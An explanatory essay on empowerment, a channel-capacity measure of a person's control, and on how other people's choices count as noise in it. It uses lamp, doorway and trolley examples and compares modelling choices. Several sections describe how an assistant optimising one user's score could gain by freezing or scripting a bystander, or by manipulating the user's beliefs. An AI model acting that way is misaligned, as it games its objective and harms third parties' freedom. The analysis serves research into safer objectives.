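# Other people's choices as noise in measures of a person's empowerment

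## What empowerment measures and where other people enter

Empowerment measures, in bits, how much control a person, an animal or a machine has over what they will later observe. It comes from information theory, the mathematics of sending messages over unreliable lines. It treats the person's action as the message sent, the world as the line that carries it, and the state the person then observes as the message received. Empowerment is high when different actions reliably lead to different observed states, and zero when the person would observe the same thing whatever they did. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed the measure in *Empowerment* in 2005 as a general-purpose drive for artificial creatures. Other researchers have since proposed giving robots and AI assistants the goal of increasing a person's empowerment.

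When someone else's choices also affect an outcome, it is harder to infer what the first person did from that outcome, so the first person's empowerment score drops. An assistant trying to raise the score may then be able to do so by making the other person more predictable or by taking away that person's choices. Anyone who computes such a measure or uses one as an objective needs to know whether it creates this incentive and whether a different formula would remove it.

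### Four doors

Suppose a person stands in a hall with four doors, each opening onto a different room. The person picks a door (A), walks through it and looks around the room (R).

Entropy, written H(R), is the uncertainty about the room before anyone looks. The formula is H(R) = −Σ p(r) log₂ p(r), where p(r) is the probability of room r. If the person picks among the doors evenly, each room has probability 1/4 and the entropy is 2 bits, which is another way of saying that two yes-or-no questions would pin the room down. The conditional entropy H(R|A) is the uncertainty about the room that remains for someone who already knows the door. In this hall it is zero. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

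I(A;R) = H(R) − H(R|A)

Here that is 2 − 0 = 2 bits, which is how much someone learns, on average, about the choice of door by looking at the room.

Mutual information depends on how the person chooses. If someone takes the first door every day, there is no uncertainty about which room they will enter, so the mutual information is zero, even though the other three doors are open. Empowerment measures what a person *could* do, so it is defined as the largest mutual information that any way of choosing would give. This maximum is the channel capacity from the person's actions to what they later observe.

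Choosing evenly among the doors can give less than the maximum. If the third and fourth doors lead to the same room, an even choice gives 1.5 bits. Taking each of the first two doors a third of the time, and splitting the remaining third between the other two, gives the maximum of log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) shows that when every action has one certain result, the score is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states within reach, so extra doors to the same room add nothing to it.

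A single choice of door is a short horizon. The 2005 definition therefore covers a sequence of n actions and one observation at the end:

Empowerment = max over p(aⁿ) of I(Aⁿ; Sₜ₊ₙ)

Aⁿ is the sequence of n actions that starts at time t, p(aⁿ) gives the probability of choosing each such sequence, and Sₜ₊ₙ is what the person observes n steps later. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv calculated this for an agent on an endless square grid in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, a companion paper of the same year. The agent can step in four directions or stand still, so after n steps it can be in any of 2n² + 2n + 1 cells. That makes 5 cells after one step and 61 after five, so the five-step score is log₂ 61, about 5.93 bits.

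In this definition, the person chooses the whole sequence of actions in advance and does not react along the way. Some later versions, including the one that *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) starts from, allow reactions. This matters when other people are around, because someone who notices a housemate's move can sometimes respond to it.

Empowerment measures only the effects of a person's actions that the person can observe. When Klyubin and his co-authors put a pushable box on the grid and gave the agent no way to perceive it, the score stayed at 5.93 bits everywhere. When the agent could perceive the box, with nothing else changed, the score rose to as much as 7.79 bits near it, because the agent could now distinguish routes that ended in the same cell but left the box in different places. Whoever sets up the measure chooses what the person observes, and this also determines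 which other people can disturb the score.

### A goal for assistants that do not know the goal

The original case for empowerment was that some assets, such as money or a high rank in a chimpanzee troop, are useful for almost anything, so a creature that does not know what it will need should keep its options open. Salge and colleagues make the same point with a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even when they have no bottle to open.

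Similarly, an assistant often cannot tell what the person it serves wants, and those wants may change within hours. In a well-known approach called the assistance game, the machine learns the person's preferences by interacting with them, but this assumes that a true set of preferences exists and that the machine can identify it. Empowerment avoids this problem because the assistant needs to model only which actions lead to which states, not which states the person likes.

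Asimov's fictional laws forbid a robot to harm a human being, but Salge and Polani (2017) argue in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* that lawyers dispute what "harm" means, and that a robot with a different body and different senses is unlikely to be able to apply the word. A robot can at least calculate a channel capacity. Salge and Polani propose it as a heuristic that runs alongside the robot's main job, not as a complete account of ethical behaviour.

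More recently, researchers still find empowerment attractive but worry more about its consequences. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) study an assistant that is told nothing about anyone's goals and learns to raise the empowerment of one person (the user) while another (the bystander) acts in the same space. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) object that channel capacity doesn't account for whether people can attain their goals or how limited their reasoning is, and that it provides no rule for combining several people's scores. But the presence of other people causes difficulty even when the assistant computes only one person's score.

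### Another person as a faulty motor

Now the person crosses the earlier hall with four different rooms in a motorised wheelchair with a faulty motor. Half the time the chair goes to the chosen door, and the other half it goes to the next door clockwise. If the person chooses evenly, all four rooms are still equally likely, so H(R) is still 2 bits. But someone who knows which door the person chose can only narrow the result to two equally likely rooms, so H(R|A) rises from 0 to 1 bit. The score is 2 − 1 = 1 bit, and no other way of choosing gives a higher score.

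Now repair the motor and bring in a housemate who, half the time and without warning, pushes the chair on to the next door. Every probability is what it was before, and so the score is again 1 bit. This holds generally. Write B for the other person's action, and suppose that the two people act at the same moment and independently. The channel from the first person's action to the outcome is then

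p(r|a) = Σ_b p(b) p(r|a,b)

The sum runs over everything the other person might do, weighted by how likely each action is, so B no longer appears in the result. The formula for empowerment uses only p(r|a), and p(r|a) alone isn't enough to tell whether the spread in outcomes came from a bad motor or from a housemate's choices.

The 2005 model divides the world into the agent's sensor, the agent's actuator and "the rest of the system". A housemate is part of the rest, as furniture is, although the model was not designed with the aim of treating people this way. Later authors do so deliberately. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) state that each agent treats the others' actions as noise, and their formula adds the effect of those actions to the error of the agent's own sensor in one term.

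The score falls in the wheelchair case because the person doesn't know whether the housemate will push. If they always knew in advance, they could aim one door short when necessary and reach any room they liked, and the score would be back at 2 bits. Salge and colleagues report that, in general, a score that averages over an unknown condition of the world is never higher than the average score of someone who knows the condition. Such knowledge is hard to get when people act simultaneously. Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv point out in *Perception-Action Loops of Multiple Agents* that one agent cannot know what another is doing at the same time step unless both draw on a common source of information. They also describe cases in which two agents share a world and neither reduces the other's empowerment, for instance because each controls a separate part of the outcome.

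The formula takes the maximum over every way the first person might choose, including ways they never would, but keeps the other person's behaviour, p(b), at whatever the modeller put in. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) gives the general rule that the input probabilities vary while the channel stays fixed. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) states that the maximising behaviour is used to score a situation, not to forecast what the human will do. The robot in that paper's model, by contrast, enters the channel as an average over its actual policy.

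The user's score depends on what the user could do and what the bystander is likely to do. It doesn't fall if the user has rigid habits, but it rises if the bystander does. If we compute the bystander's score instead, the roles swap, and the user becomes the source of noise.

Yang and colleagues use a variant called "effective empowerment", which is the mutual information calculated from how people actually behave, without taking a maximum. A user who always took the same door would score zero, however many doors were open. The measure still averages over the bystander's behaviour.

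### The lamp on the stairs

Ann and Ben share a house with a lamp over the stairs. Ann uses the switch at the bottom and Ben uses the one at the top, and flipping either switch turns the lamp on or off. Each evening Ann flips her switch or leaves it, and later she sees whether the lamp is on. If Ben never touches his switch, Ann has 1 bit of empowerment over the lamp.

Suppose Ben flips his switch on half of all evenings, with no pattern that Ann can detect. The lamp is as likely to be on as off whatever Ann does, so her score is zero. This loss of measured control, which occurs because another person's action is unknown, is called *noise*. Both outcomes are still reachable, because on any evening when Ann knew what Ben was doing, she could choose whether the lamp was on or off.

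Suppose instead that Ben cuts the power at the fuse box. Ann's score is again zero, but now knowing what Ben did wouldn't help her, because the lamp stays dark whatever she does. This is *obstruction*, where another person's action leaves fewer outcomes within reach. In the 2005 grid, an immovable box next to the agent reduces the reachable cells from 61 to 58, which lowers the five-step score from 5.93 to 5.86 bits. A person standing in a corridor would have the same effect. In practice, one action often causes both noise and obstruction. Recomputing the score as if Ben's action were known separates them. Any part of the loss that this recovers was due to noise, and the rest was due to obstruction.

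An assistant whose objective is Ann's empowerment could disconnect the switch at the top of the stairs. This is *freezing*. Ben can then do only one thing, and Ann has her bit back. The assistant could instead leave the switch connected and use reminders, small rewards or a little nagging to get Ben to flip it every evening at nine. This is *scripting*. Ben formally keeps his options, but his behaviour becomes predictable, so Ann again has 1 bit. Her score is the same whether Ben always flips the switch or never does. Even if he keeps to the script only nine evenings in ten, Ann has about half a bit.

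The assistant could also reach the same number harmlessly, for example by installing a second lamp that only Ann controls, so the objective does not require restricting Ben. But the second lamp, the dead switch and the trained housemate all get the same score, and an assistant guided only by this score will choose whichever is easiest.

### A case of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops tracking what it stood for once somebody optimises it. Empowerment stood for what a person is able to do, and a less noisy channel is a fair sign of that as long as the surroundings consist of walls, boxes and motors. Klyubin and colleagues considered an agent that raises its own score by moving to places where the channel is "less noisy", or by adapting its sensors and actuators. Because Ben is part of the channel, an assistant that can influence him can also reduce the noise by making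 him more predictable, which the score counts as an increase in the person's control.

When Ben keeps to a schedule, Ann does decide whether the lamp is on, so it seems right to count her higher score as a real gain. That is much less convincing when another person's freedom is part of what makes the outcome worth having. Suppose the outcome Ann observes is Ben's reply to a remark. Her score is highest when Ben has one fixed answer to each thing she might say, and no two answers are the same. Few people would call that an improvement for Ann, and it is certainly not one for Ben.

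Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that a related gap can grow without limit. In one of their examples, a robot chooses between two interfaces for a human who has three steps to act and might hold any of four goals. One interface lets the human attain whichever goal they hold, and it scores 3.70 bits. The other blocks every goal and offers a board of seven useless switches. The human can flip one switch or none at each step, which gives eight options per step and 9 bits over the three steps. A robot that maximises empowerment picks the board. The example doesn't depend on anyone being unpredictable, so it is not direct evidence about bystanders, but it shows that a higher capacity can come with less of what the person wanted.

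The assistant doesn't need any ill will towards the bystander to restrict them. Yang et al. imagine a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager and treats the lost flexibility of the manager's colleagues as just another feature of the environment. The noise in a user's score gives the assistant a motive to restrict someone only if that person's choices affect something the user observes and the assistant can influence those choices. Homes, offices and roads usually meet both conditions.

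## Computing one person's empowerment when someone else is acting

How much an assistant could gain by restricting a bystander depends on how much the user's score rises once the bystander becomes predictable. Calculating this requires two modelling decisions. The first is to choose the user's possible actions, the horizon and the outcome that counts as observed. The second is to choose probabilities for what the other person does. The remaining work is arithmetic, which consists of averaging over those probabilities and then finding the largest mutual information that any way of acting would give.

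### Choosing actions, horizon and outcome

The actions form a list. If the horizon is longer than one step, each entry is a complete sequence of moves, so Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, handle sequences exactly as they handle single actions. Someone with five possible moves has 125 sequences over three steps and 3,125 over five. This rapid growth is one reason published horizons tend to be short.

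A longer horizon also gives the other person time to do more. Over one step Ben can flip a switch, but over five he can cross the room and lock the door. The probabilities p(b) must then cover his sequences of actions too.

The outcome Yang and colleagues record is only the scored person's own position on the grid three steps ahead, so a bystander can lower the user's score only by affecting where the user ends up. For p(b), they make the simplest assumption, that everyone else moves at random with all moves equally likely. The accuracy of the score depends on how well this assumption holds.

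### Averaging out the other person

The formula p(r|a) = Σ_b p(b) p(r|a,b) from the wheelchair example averages over Ben's actions and gives a table with one row for each of Ann's actions and one column for each outcome. In a large world nobody can fill in this table exactly, but a simulation can estimate it by fixing Ann's action, drawing Ben's at random from p(b), running the world forward, recording the outcome and repeating.

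Yang and colleagues estimate their scores this way, but with a shortcut. Their published algorithm fixes only the first of the three moves and draws the other two at random for everybody, including the person it is scoring. The score therefore measures how much a first move still matters three steps later, and the person's own later moves count as noise along with the bystander's.

Too few simulation runs make the score too high, because chance differences between rows look like control. In the example of the lamp on the stairs, if Ben flips his switch on half of all evenings, Ann's true score is zero. With two simulated evenings for each of her actions, and the two actions weighted equally, the estimate averages 0.28 bits. With a hundred evenings for each, it averages about 0.004 bits.

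The averaging over the other person's actions must come before the maximising. In the lamp example, calculating Ann's empowerment separately for each of Ben's possible actions and then averaging the results gives 1 bit instead of zero, because this method treats Ann as knowing what Ben is doing.

### Finding the maximum

The remaining task is to find the probabilities p(a) that maximize I(A;R). The usual method is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which Suguru Arimoto and Richard Blahut published independently in 1972. It starts with all actions equally likely and repeats three calculations.

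1. Work out how likely each outcome is under the current probabilities: p(r) = Σ_a p(a) p(r|a).
2. For each action, measure how far its outcomes stand out from that mixture: d(a) = Σ_r p(r|a) log₂ [p(r|a) / p(r)].
3. Multiply each p(a) by 2 to the power d(a), then divide them all by their total so that they again add up to 1.

Each round makes actions with distinctive results more likely and actions with results similar to the others less likely. The average of d(a), weighted by p(a), is the mutual information for the current probabilities. It never falls from one round to the next, and it converges to the capacity. The starting probabilities must all be above zero, because a probability of zero stays at zero when multiplied. The base of the power must match the base of the logarithm. Salge and colleagues measure information in bits but print the third step with the exponential function,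 which needs natural logarithms.

As an example, suppose a garage door opens only if Ann and Ben both press their buttons, and Ben presses his half the time. If Ann doesn't press, the door stays shut. If she does, it opens half the time. The algorithm then runs like this:

| Round | Probability that Ann presses | Score so far (bits) | Largest d(a) (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.311 | 0.415 |
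| 2 | 0.464 | 0.317 | 0.381 |
| 3 | 0.441 | 0.320 | 0.359 |
| 4 | 0.426 | 0.321 | 0.345 |
| Limit | 0.400 | 0.322 | 0.322 |

Pressing gives a less reliable result than not pressing, so the best mix uses it less often. The capacity can never exceed the largest d(a), which is in the last column, so the true score lies between the values in the last two columns at every round.

Jung and colleagues stop when the score barely changes between rounds, which usually works but gives no upper limit on the remaining error. *Improved Capacity Upper Bounds for the Deletion Channel using a Parallelized Blahut-Arimoto Algorithm* (Pinto and Ribeiro, 2026) gives a stopping rule that limits the error. If no action's probability has grown by more than a factor of 2^ε in the latest round, the score is within ε bits of the maximum. To keep the error below 0.01 bits, the calculation can stop once no probability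 grows by more than about 0.7 per cent in a round.

The number of rounds is rarely a problem. The classic bound is proportional to 1/ε, and Fasoulakis (2024), in *Revisit the Arimoto-Blahut algorithm*, proves a much better one, proportional to the logarithm of log(m)/ε, where m is the number of actions. The main obstacle is the size of the table. Pinto and Ribeiro ran the algorithm on graphics processors for a channel with 2³¹ inputs, more than the number of 13-step sequences on a five-move grid, but they relied on the special structure of their channel, which loses bits in transit. A house with two people in it doesn't have that structure.

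Weighting all actions equally, as Yang and colleagues do, avoids the computation needed for the maximising. For the garage door this changes the result by only 0.01 bits, but the difference can be far larger. Jung and colleagues describe an agent with 100 actions, 99 of which lead to one state and the last to another. The agent has two distinct options, so its empowerment is 1 bit, but equal weights give only about 0.08 bits. The gap also tends to widen with the horizon. In a three-state world from the same paper, many of the 32 five-step sequences end in a trap. From one of the other states, equal weights give about 0.19 bits, while the empowerment is 1 bit.

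### Three ways for two actions to combine

Suppose Ann and Ben each either act (1) or don't (0), at the same time and independently, and Ben acts with probability q. The three channels below come from Capdepuy and colleagues, who use the first and third to illustrate two of their classes of channel and the second to show what agents can gain by coordinating. The scores follow from the definitions.

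**Separate outcomes, R = (A, B).** Ann and Ben each have their own lamp, and Ann sees both. If each acts half the time, all four combinations are equally likely, so H(R) is 2 bits. Knowing what Ann did still leaves Ben's lamp uncertain, so H(R|A) is 1 bit and Ann's score is 2 − 1 = 1 bit. Her score is the same if Ben acts with any other probability q, because his choice adds the same amount to both entropies. Ben's choice makes the outcome partly random, but Ann's lamp always shows what she did.

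Ann puts A coins in a jar and Ben puts in B, where each number is 0 or 1, and Ann later counts the total, R = A + B. A total of 0 or 2 shows what she did, but a total of 1 could have come from either of them. If Ben puts in a coin half the time, half of the totals are 1, and Ann's score is H(R) − H(R|A) = 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 bits. If Ben always puts in a coin or never does, every total shows what Ann did, and her score is 1 bit.

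Engineers call this case the adder channel. *Examples of MACs. Maximal Pe and zero-error capacity*, a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, also gives half a bit, because one sender's signal gets through intact half the time and is otherwise lost. Kudekar and Kasai (2011), in *Spatially Coupled Codes over the Multiple Access Channel*, add a fault that erases the reading with probability ε. Ann's score would then be (1 − ε)/2 bits if Ben's choice is random and 1 − ε bits if it is known. If one reading in five is erased, the scores are 0.4 and 0.8 bits, so knowing Ben's choice adds 0.4 bits to Ann's score, compared with 0.5 without the fault.

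The jar also shows how estimating p(r|a) from records of past behaviour can go wrong. Suppose that Ann and Ben both pay in when the shop was busy, which is half of all days, and neither pays in otherwise. The records then contain only totals of 0 and 2, which always match Ann's action, so they suggest a score of 1 bit. But if Ann chose without regard to how busy the shop was, she would have only 0.5 bits. Salge and colleagues therefore require that the actions and outcomes have no common cause. The table has to describe what would happen if Ann *made* each choice, which can't always be worked out from records.

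**A switch that reverses the other, R = A XOR B.** XOR, or "exclusive or", is 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is 1. The lamp on the stairs works this way. Once Ann's action is known, the only uncertainty left is whether Ben flipped his switch, so H(R|A) = H(q), where

H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂ (1 − q)

If Ann chooses evenly, the lamp is on half the time and H(R) is 1 bit, the maximum for two outcomes. Her score is therefore 1 − H(q).

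| What Ann observes | Ben acts half the time (q = 0.5) | Ben acts one time in ten (q = 0.1) | Ben never acts (q = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both actions separately | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| The total | 0.5 bits | 0.77 bits | 1 bit |
| XOR | 0 bits | 0.53 bits | 1 bit |

Ben is equally unpredictable throughout each column, yet in the first column Ann loses none, half or all of her score, depending on the row. Her loss therefore depends both on how hard Ben is to predict and on how strongly their actions interfere with each other in the outcome she observes.

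The XOR formula also implies that making Ben more predictable raises Ann's score most when he is already nearly predictable. Lowering q from 0.5 to 0.4 raises her score by only 0.03 bits, while lowering it from 0.1 to 0 raises her score by 0.47 bits. An assistant that followed this score would therefore gain much more from eliminating a regular housemate's last few exceptions than from making an erratic one slightly more regular.

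Other faults reduce that gain. Suppose a loose wire also reverses the lamp on one evening in ten. Ann then has 0.53 bits if Ben leaves his switch alone and 0.32 bits if he flips it one time in ten. Repairing the wire or stopping Ben would each raise her from 0.32 to 0.53 bits.

### Actions that vary in strength

Many actions are matters of degree. Suppose Ann and Ben push the same trolley, forwards or backwards and as hard as they like, and Ann measures how far it has moved. If the effects add up, the outcome is

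R = A + gB + Z

and Ann's empowerment is

E = ½ log₂ (1 + P / (N + g²P′))

- P is the limit on the average square of Ann's push, which engineers call her power.
- P′ is the variance of Ben's push, meaning how widely it varies around its average.
- g is how far a push from Ben moves the trolley, compared with an equal push from Ann.
- N is the variance of Z, the error in Ann's measurement.

The fraction compares the variation Ann can cause with the variation from all other sources. The formula assumes that Ben's push and the measurement error are independent and Gaussian. If they follow other distributions with the same variances, Ann's score is at least as high. *A New Outer Bound and the Noisy-Interference Sum-Rate Capacity for Gaussian Interference Channels* (Shang, Kramer and Chen, 2007) uses the same expression, with N set to 1, for a radio receiver that treats another transmitter's signal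 as noise.

With P = P′ = 10, N = 1 and g = 1, the fraction is 10/11 and Ann's score is about 0.47 bits. If Ben stands still, P′ is zero, the fraction is 10 and the score is about 1.73 bits. The score is the same if he pushes equally hard every time, because a constant push shifts every result by the same distance and P′ is still zero. Ben can't obstruct Ann in this model, so her entire loss comes from the noise he adds.

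The coupling g sets how much Ben interferes with Ann, as the choice between separate lamps, jar and switches did before. With the other values unchanged, Ann has 1.67 bits of empowerment at g = 0.1, 0.97 at g = 0.5 and 0.16 at g = 2. Radio engineers can deal with very strong interference by decoding the other transmitter's message first and subtracting it, as Shang and colleagues describe. This works because the other transmitter uses a known code. Ann can't remove Ben's pushes this way because they aren't in code.

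How much Ben's pushing lowers Ann's score depends heavily on the assumed measurement error. If Ann's measurements were perfect and Ben stood still, she could distinguish infinitely many pushes and her score would be infinite. Modellers therefore assume some error, even where the simulated world has none. With N = 1, Ben's pushing lowers Ann's score by 1.26 bits. With N = 0.01, it lowers her score by 4.48 bits, because her score without him rises to 4.98 while her score with him stays near 0.5. So a modeller who picks a very small N, perhaps only to keep the calculation finite, also greatly increases what an assistant gains by keeping Ben still.

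When actions affect the outcome in several directions, Ann has to divide her power among them. A procedure called water-filling finds the best division by giving power first to the directions with the least noise. Suppose that Ann can also push the trolley sideways, that Ben can't, and that she has a total power of 10. When Ben pushes, the noise is 11 forwards and 1 sideways, so she puts all her power into the sideways direction and scores 1.73 bits. When he stands still, she puts 5 into each direction and scores 2.58 bits. His pushing therefore lowers her score by 0.85 bits, compared with a reduction of 1.26 bits when she couldn't push sideways.

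Water-filling remains the standard method for a single agent, as in *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control* (2026), and Shah and colleagues extend it to many coupled agents. The dynamics they study aren't simple sums, so they treat the effect of small actions as linear and apply the Gaussian formula to that approximation. They use natural logarithms, so dividing their scores by 0.693 converts them to bits.

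### Two people in a corridor

Capdepuy and colleagues also place two agents in a row of tiles, where the collisions are physical. Ann stands on the left and Ben on the right. They act at the same time, and each can step left, step right or stay. They can't share a tile, and a step into someone who stays put or is coming the other way has no effect. If both step toward the same empty tile, one of them gets it at random. Ann sees where both of them end up.

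Suppose Ben chooses evenly among his three moves. With two empty tiles between them, he and Ann can't collide in one step, so her empowerment is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. With one empty tile between them it is 1.44 bits, and when they stand side by side it is 1.18. Side by side, the result always distinguishes her step left from her other moves, but staying and stepping right lead to the same result whenever Ben stays or steps towards her, which is two times in three. If Ann could see only her own tile in that position, her empowerment would drop to 1.10 bits, because Ben's position gives some evidence of what she did.

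Bumping into each other does not always lower people's empowerment. Capdepuy and colleagues point out that if Ann and Ben stand side by side and can only step left or right, Ann still has one full bit of empowerment. Ben's step affects where she ends up, but no result of her left step can also follow from her right step.

With all three moves available and the two standing side by side, a predictable Ben can be better or worse for Ann than a random one. If he always stays, he blocks her way to the right, and her score falls from 1.18 bits to 1. If he always steps to the right, her score rises to 1.58. An assistant maximising Ann's score here would have a reason to make Ben step right, but not to keep him where he is.

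## Choosing how to represent the other people

To score Ann's empowerment, a modeller has to choose a probability distribution, p(b), over Ben's actions. The formula works with any distribution, but the choice affects how accurate the score is and what an assistant can gain by changing Ben. Making Ben calmer raises Ann's score if p(b) follows his real behaviour, but not if the modeller fixes p(b) in advance.

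### Random, actual or strategic behaviour

The simplest model treats all of Ben's actions as equally likely, whatever he really does. With the lamp on the stairs, this gives Ann a score of zero. An assistant can't raise that score by scripting Ben's behaviour, for example by persuading him to leave his switch alone, because the calculation would still treat his flips as random. In *Maximization of Potential Information Flow as a Universal Utility for Collective Behaviour* (2007), Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv moved their simulated agents at random to avoid building any particular structure into the environment, though they accept that random behaviour is itself a very particular case.

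A random model doesn't remove the incentive to disconnect Ben's switch, however. If the assistant disconnects it, the calculation still draws random flips, but they no longer reach the lamp, and Ann's score rises from 0 to 1 bit. The modeller has fixed p(b), but disconnecting the switch changes p(r|a,b). So the random model removes the reward for freezing Ben only if the simulated Ben keeps moving when the real one can't. Yang and colleagues argue that their random model removed the incentive to freeze the bystander, and their explanation depends on this detail of the simulation.

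The random model can also be badly wrong about Ben. If he never touches his switch, Ann has 1 bit, but the model gives her zero, and an assistant would gain a full bit by disconnecting a switch that nobody uses. Treating Ben's actions as equally likely isn't neutral either, because the probabilities depend on how the modeller lists the actions. If the list contains flipping the switch, leaving it, waving and sitting down, Ben flips the switch one evening in four under the model, and Ann's score becomes 0.19 bits.

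The obvious alternative is to estimate p(b) from what Ben does. Ann's score is then accurate, but it rises by the same amount whether the assistant disconnects Ben's switch or trains him to leave it alone. Yang and colleagues define their measure this way, but their algorithm draws other people's moves at random. The computed score therefore lacks the incentive to control a bystander's behavior that the definition implies.

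A modeller could also record Ben's habits before the assistant arrives and fix p(b) to match them. The score is then accurate at first, and scripting does not raise it. It becomes inaccurate if Ben changes his habits for his own reasons.

Shah and colleagues model other people without using records of behaviour. They assume that all agents spread their actions to maximise their own empowerment, and look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that nobody can improve on by changing only their own. In the earlier trolley example, they therefore assume that Ben's pushes vary as widely as his strength allows. Ann's score is 0.47 bits even if the real Ben stands still all day, so the assistant can't raise it by calming him. But it can raise the score to 1.29 bits by weakening him, cutting the limit on his average squared push from 10 to 1.

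An equilibrium may also leave the score undetermined. If Ann flips her switch half the time, the lamp gives no information about Ben's choice, so all his habits are equally good for his own empowerment. Each of them is then part of an equilibrium, and Ann's score could be anything from 0 to 1 bit. Shah and colleagues cite conditions under which their algorithm converges to a single answer. Their agents use a different model to pick an actual move, comparing their options as if everyone else did nothing at that step.

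Another possibility is to use Ann's own expectations. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) includes people's expectations about how others will behave, such as those based on social norms. Its metric is based on the goals people can attain, not on bits, but a modeller could put Ann's expectations into the channel formula as p(b). Her score would then rise whenever she became more confident about Ben, rightly or wrongly. An assistant that convinced her he never touched his switch would raise her score to 1 bit, even though the lamp would be as unpredictable as before.

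### A doorway blocked half the time

A modeller can also calculate Ann's score as if she knew what Ben was doing. This is *conditional empowerment*:

Conditional empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A;R|B), where I(A;R|B) = Σ_b p(b) I(A;R|B = b)

Suppose Ann can try to walk through a doorway or stay where she is, and the outcome is which side of it she ends up on. If the doorway is always clear, she has 1 bit of empowerment. Now suppose Ben blocks the doorway half the time, and Ann can't see him.

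If Ann knew whether Ben was there, she would have 1 bit when the doorway was clear and 0 bits when it was blocked. Her conditional empowerment is the average, 0.5 bits.

If she doesn't know, ending up on the near side is ambiguous, because she may have stayed or she may have met Ben. Let p be the probability that she tries. She gets through with probability p/2, so H(R) = H(p/2). Staying has a certain result and trying has two equally likely ones, so H(R|A) = p. The mutual information is

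I(A;R) = H(p/2) − p

This is largest at p = 2/5, where it equals log₂(5/4), or about 0.32 bits. The garage door example gave the same value because it is the same channel, with Ben's button in place of the clear doorway.

The drop from 1 to 0.5 bits is obstruction, which remains even when Ann knows where Ben is, and the further drop from 0.5 to 0.32 bits is noise. The split between the two depends on how often Ben blocks the doorway. If he blocks it one time in ten, Ann has 0.9 bits when she knows where he is and 0.76 when she doesn't, so she loses 0.10 bits to obstruction and 0.14 to noise.

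An assistant that maximised Ann's conditional empowerment would still gain half a bit by keeping Ben out of the doorway, compared with 0.68 bits under the ordinary score. Conditioning still requires a choice of p(b), because the average depends on how often Ben is there. The assistant can gain the half bit by persuading Ben to stand elsewhere if p(b) follows his real habits, but only by physically barring him if p(b) is fixed.

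### What the outcome records

Conditional empowerment also results from a change that looks unrelated, which is to include Ben's action in the outcome Ann observes. The proof takes two lines:

I(A;R,B) = I(A;B) + I(A;R|B), by the chain rule for mutual information

I(A;R,B) = I(A;R|B), because I(A;B) = 0 when A and B are independent

This holds for every p(a), so the maximum is the same. Cover and Chiang, in *Duality Between Channel Capacity and Rate Distortion With Two-Sided State Information*, use the same step for a receiver who knows the channel's state. *Asymptotic Estimates in Information Theory with Non-Vanishing Error Probabilities* (2015) likewise treats the output and the state together as the output of a new channel.

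Other people's freedom therefore counts as noise in empowerment only to the extent that the outcome doesn't show what they did. If Ann sees both the lamp and whether Ben flipped his switch, she has 1 bit of empowerment, however erratic he is. If she later learns whether he was in the doorway, she has 0.5 bits, because knowing this removes the noise but not the obstruction.

The corridor from the previous section shows the same split between obstruction and noise. When Ben moved at random next to Ann and she saw both their positions, she had 1.18 bits. Conditioning on Ben's move gives the same value, so the entire loss from 1.58 bits was obstruction. When she saw only her own tile, she had 1.10 bits, and the additional loss of about 0.07 bits was noise.

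Published models differ widely in how they represent other people. Yang and colleagues record only the scored person's position, and the agents in Shah and colleagues' experiments sense only their own angle. In both cases, other people's moves can show up only as disturbances to the scored agent. Capdepuy and colleagues let each agent see the full state of the world after both have acted, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use the whole sequence of states. Both choices leave much less room for noise. Two modellers studying the same house could therefore both call their measure empowerment and disagree about whether Ben's unpredictability lowers Ann's score.

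It may be better not to record everything, because empowerment covers only effects that the agent itself can perceive. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, distinguish these from what an all-knowing observer would detect. By that standard, Ben's switch belongs in the outcome only if Ann can see it. Each extra variable also multiplies the number of columns in the table, so the estimate needs more simulation runs.

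The proof also requires that Ben doesn't react to Ann. Over several steps he often will, and then I(A;B) is no longer zero. Suppose Ben copies Ann, flipping his switch whenever she flips hers. The lamp never changes, so she has no control over it, even after conditioning on Ben's action. But if the outcome includes his action, her score is 1 bit, all of it from her influence on him. So recording what Ben does removes the reward for making him predictable in advance, but it can add a reward for making him respond to Ann. Klyubin and colleagues avoid this by conditioning only on known circumstances that the agent's actions don't affect.

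### A full bit for both people

Conditioning can overstate a person's control, as the lamp example shows. Given what Ben did, the lamp's state reveals what Ann did, so her conditional empowerment is 1 bit, and by the same reasoning so is Ben's. Yet if both flip their switches at random and at the same moment, neither controls the lamp.

The two scores can't both describe usable control, because a lamp with two states carries at most 1 bit. Capdepuy and colleagues use I(A;R|B) as a limit on what one agent can send, and add a separate limit on the total that both agents can send. Reporting only the two conditional scores leaves out the limit on the total.

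One problem is that information about a person's action doesn't show whether they got the result they wanted. In an example from Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, a human has two possible goals. One interface delivers the goal the human is pursuing nine times in ten, and a rewired one delivers the other goal just as often. An observer learns 0.9 bits about the human's goal in both cases, but with the rewired interface the human never reaches that goal.

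Timing also matters, but Ann's conditional score is 1 bit whether she learns Ben's move before or after she acts. She needs to know it beforehand to choose whether the lamp is on. Learning it afterwards only lets her work out what her own flip did.

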